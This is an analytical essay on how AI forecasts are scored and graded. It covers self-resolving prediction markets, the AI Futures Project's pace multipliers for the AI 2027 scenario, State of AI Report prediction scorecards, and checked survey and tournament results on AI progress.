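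Rewarding people for matching a panel's forecast therefore motivated them about as well as rewarding them for matching the actual outcome. But the questions were about the next four weeks, and everyone could look up the same recent figures. When forecasters expect everyone to find the same facts, their best guess of the panel's forecast is close to their best guess of the outcome. The experiment can't show that this remains true for questions about AI in 2060, where experts lack shared facts and often start from different theories.

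The second study shows that agreement between forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was near the teams' 75th percentile, and errors in the totals don't prove that the policy ranking was wrong. But the two teams shared a large error that scoring them against each other could not have revealed.

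The method also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. If only a developer's staff have seen an unreleased model, an employee who expects the other team not to know about it would earn more by forecasting as if it didn't exist. Obscure articles are less of a concern, since Karger and colleagues calculate that a fifty-person team has only a 0.5% chance of missing a document that each member has a 10% chance of finding. In a survey after the pandemic study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by small amounts on average.

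### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each give a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
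3. When it closes, the final forecast r becomes the standard. A forecaster who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

If a forecaster raises the probability from 40% to 60% and the final forecast is 70%, the formula scores her at 0.23 with base-2 logarithms. If the final forecast is 30%, her score is −0.23.

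The random closing and the flat fee are meant to stop people from misleading those who come after them. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, a market starts at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence could have led her to 99%, but it leads her to 49%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing, so he nearly copies her, and his forecast determines her payment. Under a simple version of the scoring rule, she earns −0.693 if she honestly reports 49% and −0.055 if she falsely reports 99%, because the rule rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement. When many people with their own evidence come between her and the final forecast, that evidence cancels the effect of her lie, and her best guess about the final forecast becomes her own honest belief.

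Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI, since forecasters read the same charts and often the same few blogs. A popular chart could mislead all of them, including the last one. There are also equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer whatever they believe. Forecasters earn nothing in these, which makes them unattractive but doesn't rule them out. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call empirical tests the most important next step.

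*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)*, a review of such methods, is harsher about ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price, calling them a bubble with no fundamental value because traders profit only from predicting what other traders will believe. The review also discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. Its organisers paid traders at the final prices because the replications took too long. The result is not clear evidence that self-settlement works, because the traders thought they were betting on the replications themselves. The random closing and flat fee proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues make manipulation harder, but traders could still profit from a mistake that everyone shares.

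An organiser who uses either method for distant AI milestones should therefore ask each forecaster for both her own forecast and the forecast she expects from the others. A large gap between the two is a sign that people are trying to match the group rather than to be accurate. The organiser can also give the first a Brier score if the outcome ever becomes known.

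## How are scenarios and lists of predictions graded?

All of these scoring rules need a probability, and most public predictions about AI come without one. *AI 2027* describes events month by month but doesn't give a probability for each one, and annual lists of predictions rarely do either. Graders instead measure how fast the world is moving along the predicted path, give each claim a status such as "on track", or count hits and misses. Well-known records of these three kinds have reported 65%, 51% and 57% respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a speed, the second is a share of favourable labels, and the third is a hit rate that counts some misses as half right.

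### How fast is reality moving through *AI 2027*?

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For numerical predictions, it estimated a pace multiplier. Let t₀ be the scenario's start date, t today's date, and s the date for which the scenario predicted today's actual value. The multiplier is (s − t₀)/(t − t₀). If a scenario starts in April and the actual value in December is the one it predicted for August, four months of predicted progress took eight months, so the multiplier is 0.5.

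*AI 2027* started from a score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score the project counted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If the predicted score rises in a straight line from 72% to 85%, it reaches 74.5% after 2.5/13 of the time, so the multiplier is about 0.19. A curve that flattens near 100% gives a similar multiplier, about 0.16.

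The choice of score matters much more. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. Using the 80% score raises the multiplier to 0.62. The higher scores probably come from runs in which the model made several attempts and submitted the best. *AI 2027* didn't specify how many attempts its predicted score allowed, so both graders can defend their numbers.

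A short delay also lowers the multiplier more when it is measured early. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario's leading company reached that value in June, so OpenAI took about six months to make a gain that took a little over two in the scenario, for a multiplier of roughly 0.4. The same four-month delay would give 0.87 if measured after thirty months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

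The multiplier works worst for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of improving AI software, because nobody can observe uplift directly. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its old estimate for the beginning of that year. To see how this affects a grade, suppose a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.2 and predicts 1.5 a year later, when the grader's best estimate is 1.25. Measured from 1.2, uplift has made a sixth of the predicted rise. But if the true starting value was 1.05, uplift rose by 0.20, two thirds of the predicted 0.30. These numbers are invented, but the project did grade from its original starting value, which one of the authors told its readers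 was arguably too harsh. Grading this way is fair for measuring how far uplift is behind schedule, but it doesn't measure well how fast uplift is growing.

The project gave two multipliers for METR's 80% time horizon, after adjusting for Time Horizon 1.1. The multiplier was 1.04 against a central run of its April 2025 model, in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was 0.66 against the curve the project had published, because that graph contained an error. An event due in March 2027 would arrive in February 2027 at a pace of 1.04, and in March 2028 at 0.66. The intended curve is the better test of the project's reasoning. But readers saw the published one, and a grader who accepts a corrected curve has to trust that the forecaster would also have corrected an error that made the forecast look good. The project published both figures, which is the best a grader can do here.

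### From fifteen multipliers to one headline

The project grouped its 15 quantitative predictions into categories and averaged across the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the project's headline figure was roughly 65%. Counting the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Computing power has a lot of weight in the single count because it is the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, and it was mostly on pace. For illustration, suppose those seven predictions were exactly on schedule, scoring 1, and the other eight averaged 0.53. The mean over all fifteen would be 0.75. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.53, the mean would be 0.62. The two means differ only because of the weights, and both are close to the project's real figures.

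The project preferred categories because it thinks the main uncertainty about AI's future is how capable systems will be for a given amount of compute, and graders can measure capability directly. This is a good reason, and the choice made the project's own scenario look worse. But it published the weights together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it chose the weights before it knew the results. Anyone who writes a scenario now could publish the weights with it.

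### Turning a speed into a date

If events keep unfolding at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, every later event is delayed in proportion. *AI 2027* begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and reaches full automation of coding at about the start of 2027. The AI Futures Project calculates the new date for that milestone as 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace. The same calculation works for superintelligence, which the scenario reaches at the end of 2027.

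| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the date of coding automation by about a year. The project also adjusted its headline dates to a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

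A constant pace is a strong assumption for a scenario whose main claim is that progress will accelerate. The scenario's 2025 events happen before AI takes over AI research, and many people who reject the ending would have predicted them too, so a good grade for 2025 can't settle the disagreement about what comes later. For example, a commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* calls most of the earlier developments "more or less priced-in" and starts to disagree with the scenario at Agent-2, the fictional system that triples the speed of research.

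The time-horizon prediction shows how a forecast can be on schedule one December and far behind by the next, even if the real trend doesn't slow. The central run that earned the 1.04 reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Metavert lists GPT-5.2, one of the best models at the end of 2025, at 66 minutes. Reaching 120 hours a year later would take nearly seven doublings, each in less than two months, while recent estimates put the actual doubling time at around four months. The project's newer model also includes a run that the project describes as moving at *AI 2027*'s speed, which reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026. That target is about 17 times the first, so a grader has to choose between them before computing any multiplier.

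### The August revision

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Using 75%, it calculated that its "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. At 60%, a pace that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo also considered, it would arrive in early 2028.

Some of the rise from 65% probably reflects faster progress, but the project had also changed the list. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, split uplift into public and internal estimates, and left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. Dropping an old miss raises the average even if nothing in the world has changed. If ten predictions average 0.65 and one of them stands at 0.19, removing that one lifts the average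 to 0.70. Dropping compute predictions that were on pace lowers the average, so the net effect isn't obvious. Leaving out expired predictions makes sense for a grader who wants to know where the world stands now, but it discards evidence about how good the forecasters were.

The scenario's largest numerical error in August was on public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI. The survey the authors had chosen as a measure showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but forecasters rarely look for a better measure after a correct prediction, and reconsidering measures only after misses can bias grades in the forecaster's favor.

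Kokotajlo's own practice suggests that a multiplier should move a forecast only slightly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he took the date from the project's model and moved it one month earlier to allow for the 75% pace. He also found it interesting that the pace gave a date similar to those from the project's three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. But the multiplier is built partly from time horizons, revenue and uplift, and the same people estimated the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate methods would be.

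### Sentences without numbers

Most of *AI 2027* is prose, which can't be graded with a multiplier. The AI Futures Project instead quoted the passages on 2025 in order, commented on each, and judged most of them on pace. Some were plainly right. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that order food, and in July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip. One passage was plainly wrong. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project found a lead of two months at most.

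Others depend on how lenient the grader is. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The project didn't find especially heavy use of this kind but judged the prediction correct in spirit. It marked bioweapon capabilities as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their own risk levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher level, which is a precaution, not a finding about what the model can do. Another reader took "frequently updated" models to mean ones retrained every day or week. One of the scenario's authors replied that the scenario puts such continual learning in 2027, so it wasn't a prediction for 2025.

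A grader shouldn't give a scenario credit for predictions that were already true when it was published. *AI 2027* says that the leading company has a written specification of how its model should behave. The project noted that this was already true on publication and called it an easy prediction. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) made a similar complaint about an early *AI 2027* tracker, which was claiming "100% accuracy" by July 2025.

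Predictions left out of a grading are harder to notice than lenient verdicts. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that the scenario seemed to have companies keeping their best models to themselves for months, while customers were actually getting new coding agents within about a month. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. A grader is less likely to forget a claim when working from a numbered list of every claim, drawn up before looking at the outcomes.

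The August update rated the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. It also rated a smaller claim, that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, basically right. The version on the project's blog supports this with a measured gap of about seven months. Another copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives about four months, adds that the measure probably understates the gap, and reaches the same verdict. Either gap may reasonably count as basically right, but without a stated tolerance it is hard to say what gap would have counted as wrong.

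A low score on details may not reflect badly on a scenario's authors. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, scenario co-author Eli Lifland said they had tried to give their most likely answers to the big questions, such as when AI would automate human work and whether it would share human goals. They filled in the rest with specifics they knew were improbable, such as the particular goals their fictional AI acquires, which they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Lifland also warned against choosing the most likely event at every step. If something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, yet there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some surprises, and it will usually get their content or timing wrong. Giving every sentence equal weight in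 grading would reward a duller and less realistic story.

### Six labels and no way to fail

An independent tracker of *AI 2027*, maintained by a reader in Hamburg, divides the scenario into 53 predictions. Each has a page with the original claim, evidence on both sides, links to sources, and a note on what would change its status. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each change. In spring 2026, the statuses were as follows.

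| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The keeper adds the top three rows and reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% if one leaves out the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if one also leaves out those marked "emerging". Counting only the confirmed predictions gives 26%. These other totals are just as easy to defend, so a headline drawn from this table could support almost any opinion of the scenario.

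None of the six labels means "wrong". The worst is "behind", which suggests that the prediction will still come true. That works for judging whether a scenario's events will eventually happen, but it leaves out the deadlines. The keeper has described the scenario's 65% target on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as basically confirmed, just late. But the target wasn't met by the predicted date, so the prediction failed. A two-year scorecard (2026) for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* does use "wrong", for his claim that open-source AI would fade, and marks his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 as "open".

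A grader who labels a prediction "on track" should be making a claim that readers can check. If the prediction concerns a quantity that grows steadily, the label can mean that today's value is at or above the level the predicted path requires. But a single event, such as a government taking over an AI company, may have no intermediate values to check. The label is then the grader's own forecast and needs a probability. If the keeper defined "on track" as at least a 70% chance of coming true by the original date, seven or more of the ten predictions with that label should come true, and readers could check this in 2028. Currently, an "on track" prediction that fails will move to "behind" without lowering anyone's score.

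A grader who marks a prediction "emerging" commits to even less, because the status means that some evidence exists but not how much, or whether more should have appeared by now. A quarter of the predictions have this status. The tracker requires explicit evidence before a prediction can move beyond it, which protects against premature confirmation. An expiry date would protect against leaving failed predictions open. If a prediction for the end of 2026 is still "emerging" in January 2027, it should count as a miss unless the grader can argue otherwise.

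Patterns in the labels can also come partly from how the predictions are worded. The keeper observes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Claims about security and government are on time or early, while most claims about capability are late. Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own supports this, since the scenario gave that ability to Agent-2 in early 2027. But *AI 2027* usually states its capability claims as numbers, such as 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and many of its risk claims as descriptions, such as an AI being "a good hacker". A model that scores 84% misses the number, but models with very different levels of skill could fit the description. Testing the pattern would require comparing risk and capability claims that are equally precise.

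### What is a partial hit worth?

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Counting only full hits gives a score of 33/69, or 48%. Counting each partial as half a hit gives (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57%, and counting partials as full hits gives 67%.

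How much credit a partial gets mattered less for most of the report's history, because only eight of the first 59 predictions were partials. The latest set, made in 2025, has two hits, five partials and three misses, so it scores 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether a partial gets no credit, half credit or full credit. Adding this set to the record lowered the overall hit rate from 53% to 48% with no credit for partials, but only from 59% to 57% with half credit.

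By the report's definition, a partial is directionally right but fails a specific condition, for example by having the right trend and the wrong company. The reasons in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) show that the five have less in common than this suggests:

- AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but experts didn't broadly agree that they were significant.
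- A film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. A short film won a festival's public vote, and a cinema chain declined to show it after a backlash, but wide acclaim was not established.
- A cyberattack using deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The Security Council discussed AI, but the authors found no emergency debate prompted by an attack.
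- President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued an order against state laws, but the authors found no such ruling.
- Opposition to data centers would sway certain elections in November 2026. It became a campaign issue, but nobody had voted when the report came out.

The disputes over the discovery and the film are about quality, so half credit is a reasonable way to record disagreement. The emergency debate and the court ruling hadn't happened by the deadline, and a prediction market would probably have resolved both as "no". The election forecast was unresolved rather than half right, and the authors could have left it open for a few more weeks. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) nevertheless lists the election forecast among the report's strongest calls.

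Half credit especially raises the scores of predictions that join two events. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an executive order will be issued and that the Supreme Court will strike it down within the year. If the order has a 60% chance of being issued and, once issued, a 10% chance of being struck down, the chance of both is only 6%. The forecaster gets a full point if both happen and half a point if only the order is issued, which has a 54% chance, so the expected score is 0.33. A forecaster can therefore add a dramatic, unlikely ending to a safe prediction and still get a respectable score. Grading the two events separately would remove this advantage.

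Some of the full hits are also graded generously. One 2021 prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best existing one with a tenth of its parameters. The scorecard counts this as a hit because a model with about a fifth of the parameters "almost matched" it, at 89.53% against 90.88%. A 2023 prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The evidence given for that hit is that a song had "already" done this and that another had reached number 27 in Germany. A 2021 forecast that game-playing agents would surpass humans counts as a hit because two systems made progress in that direction. A prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company became a hit after the 2024 edition broadened it to "acquires or builds", although the report says it never edits the original wording. Counting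 these four as partial hits would cut the strict rate to 42% and the half-credit rate to 54%.

The authors publish a reason beside every verdict, and without those reasons nobody could make this criticism. They also apply their deadlines firmly in some cases. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 they marked the prediction as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls, but the verdict remained a miss. Under the Hamburg tracker's labels, the same prediction would have been "behind" in 2019 and "confirmed" three years later.

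### One prediction under three methods, and how hard it was

The grading methods preserve different information about *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The pace multiplier of 0.19 records the size of the shortfall. The tracker lists the forecast as "behind" until a model passes 85%, after which the totals may no longer show the delay. Under the State of AI Report's rules, the forecast would be a miss or perhaps a partial, since the definition of a partial includes thresholds that AI "approached but not crossed". Scores of 74.5% and 84.9% could then both receive half a point.

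The multiplier keeps the most information, but it assumes that events are following the scenario's path, and an average can hide the fact that they aren't. One prediction at 1.5 and another at zero average 0.75, as do two predictions that are both a little late, but "75% of the pace" accurately describes only the second case. The quantitative average also excluded "China Wakes Up", because that event hadn't started and so had no pace to measure. Readers therefore need the separate list of events that went differently as well as the multiplier.

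None of the three records measures how hard its predictions were. The State of AI Report argues that its record should not be compared with a coin flip, because most of its forecasts are about unusual events. Some are, such as forecasts that a particular benchmark will be beaten or a particular company will go public. But it also predicted that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. Both predictions were hits, and neither required anything unusual to happen.

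A fair comparison requires an estimate of how likely each prediction seemed when it was made. If well-informed outsiders would have given the 69 forecasts an average chance of 25%, about 17 hits would be expected, and 33 would be impressive. If the average were 50%, 34 or 35 hits would be expected, and 33 would show no special insight. The estimates have to come from the time of the forecast, because knowing what happened could influence people asked today what they would have thought in 2019.

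The report's website now lets readers vote on its nine predictions for 2027. If the votes are dated and saved before the outcomes are known, they could show which predictions were bold and which were safe. The report says that every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but the full text of one is "AGI 2027", so votes on that one would be less useful.

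## How accurate have AI forecasts been when checked?

Reader votes on the State of AI Report's new predictions can't show how surprising its 33 earlier correct predictions were. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because they collect numerical forecasts from many people before anyone knows the outcome. The main sets of these forecasts that have been checked date from 2019 to 2025. In them, forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests more often than they overestimated it, and they made large errors in both directions about AI's effects on the wider world. Few of the outcomes are independent, so they support weaker conclusions than the number of questions suggests.

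### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents to its survey through the social network X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey therefore sampled people who already expected fast progress, and its results may not apply to AI researchers in general.

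| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
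| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column covers the 111 to 149 people per question who also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the outcome. Over the five tests, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% expected, though Epoch AI probably calculated the OSWorld figure before the organisers corrected that outcome. The ranges for revenue were much too narrow.

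The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because it pooled forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which cancelled most of the error. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the highest known score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before it had a median about 30% below the eventual outcome, and later ones had a median about 10% above. The review's author had expected a score clearly above 50%, and thinks he read too much into o3's jump.

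A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. On Cybench, many argued that developers would be reluctant to report a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability and bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that progress would be fast because developers compete hard for a good score. Both arguments are reasonable, but each moved the forecasts in the wrong direction. Some respondents also didn't extrapolate the trend on Cybench, which would have helped more than thinking about incentives.

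The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. (The organisers annulled the question on persuasion.)

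Respondents were furthest off on the weapons question. A model could earn the "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many respondents doubted that a model could come up with anything new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would give novices much help, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

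### Why did respondents miss the growth in revenue?

Respondents' median revenue forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times their outdated starting figure. If they had applied the same growth to the better figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion, and their error would have been about 40% smaller. Epoch AI instead assumes that they would have tripled the better figure, which gives $19.2 billion. Most of the error remains under either assumption. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold.

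Some may also have misread the question, which was about annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year), not total revenue for 2025. The 33 written explanations provide little evidence of this. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell.

Forecasts of public concern about AI, by contrast, were too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major political issue during 2025. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The measure also sets a high bar, because someone very worried about AI may still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem.

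### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

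Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results. MATH consists of math contest problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
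| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65:1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four depended on the same general improvement in language models. If they count as a single observation, the odds are between 2:1 and 4:1, the range of the ratios on individual rows.

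The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI forecasts may come partly from a habit of optimism about their own subject. That optimism would have made their forecasts less accurate if AI had stalled.

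Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Institute explains that such rules work well for unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

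### A forecast for 2030, reached within months

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed on December 20.

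A reader's comment under that article makes the result look less dramatic. The section had 15 problems, so 33% means five of them, and the median expert had forecast about two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Five successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58% on similar problems. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. The panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was probably too low as well.

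Another LEAP question was about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare the two at predicting real events. In a survey published in February 2026, the superforecasters expected this by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). That July, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters.

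If so, all three groups may again have underestimated the pace of progress, though AI would only have matched superforecasters, not beaten them. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters and does forecasting for clients, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark has a fundamental flaw and that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it concedes that its sample is small. It also points to Metaculus' quarterly contests, where professional forecasters have beaten the AI systems by a large margin. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the Metaculus results don't depend on its judgement.

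### Steinhardt's contest

The tendency to underestimate AI on tests first became well known through a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began in 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests in June of each of the next four years. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best score was 50.3%. The best score on MMLU was also one they had considered very unlikely.

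The paper with the new MATH record appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been too high instead of too low. A tracker that recorded only the direction of the error would not have shown that the forecasters had badly underestimated the progress about to come. The forecasters overestimated performance on the only robustness test, which measured how well image-recognition systems handle deliberately misleading pictures.

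A year later the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the forecasts that various groups made in 2022, with the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself at the top, followed by the AI experts from the existential-risk tournament, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. Steinhardt's own forecasts held up well, as the results fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles.

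Steinhardt could not score the two tournament groups directly because their forecasts were for 2024, not 2023, so he compared them with a newer Metaculus forecast for 2024. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. This comparison favours the experts, but it uses another forecast rather than an actual result. Steinhardt also warns that he had only two results for judging his own forecasts. These were closely related, since GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record.

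*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, draws a stronger conclusion from the contest, which is that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But the experts Steinhardt had in mind in the first year had made informal remarks in hallways, while those in the second year gave written probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be right. He thinks the extra effort probably explains some of the difference. Experts who agree to register forecasts are also a select group, which may explain some of it too, and nobody can separate these effects from real learning.

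Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, which few graders do. For MATH, he had listed likely sources of improvement in advance, such as larger models and better methods for step-by-step reasoning. Most contributed about as much as he had expected. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data, and that a new record-setting model could be worse than the previous one in some respects. Such a check can expose a lucky forecast even when there are too few outcomes for a meaningful score.

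### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned this tournament in 2019. Prieto found an average log score of 0.701 on its 69 resolved questions, compared with 2.17 on all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a quantity. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the uniform baseline, which scores zero, but by a smaller margin than is usual on Metaculus.

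The score depends partly on the range that the question writer chose, so the difference between 0.701 and 2.17 doesn't measure how much harder AI is to predict. If a writer doubles the range by adding values that nobody thinks possible, the same forecast gains one bit, although the forecaster knows nothing more. An earlier series of Metaculus questions on AI averaged 1.766 on its 11 numerical questions, much closer to the site's norm. Its forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, so either the people or the questions could explain the better score.

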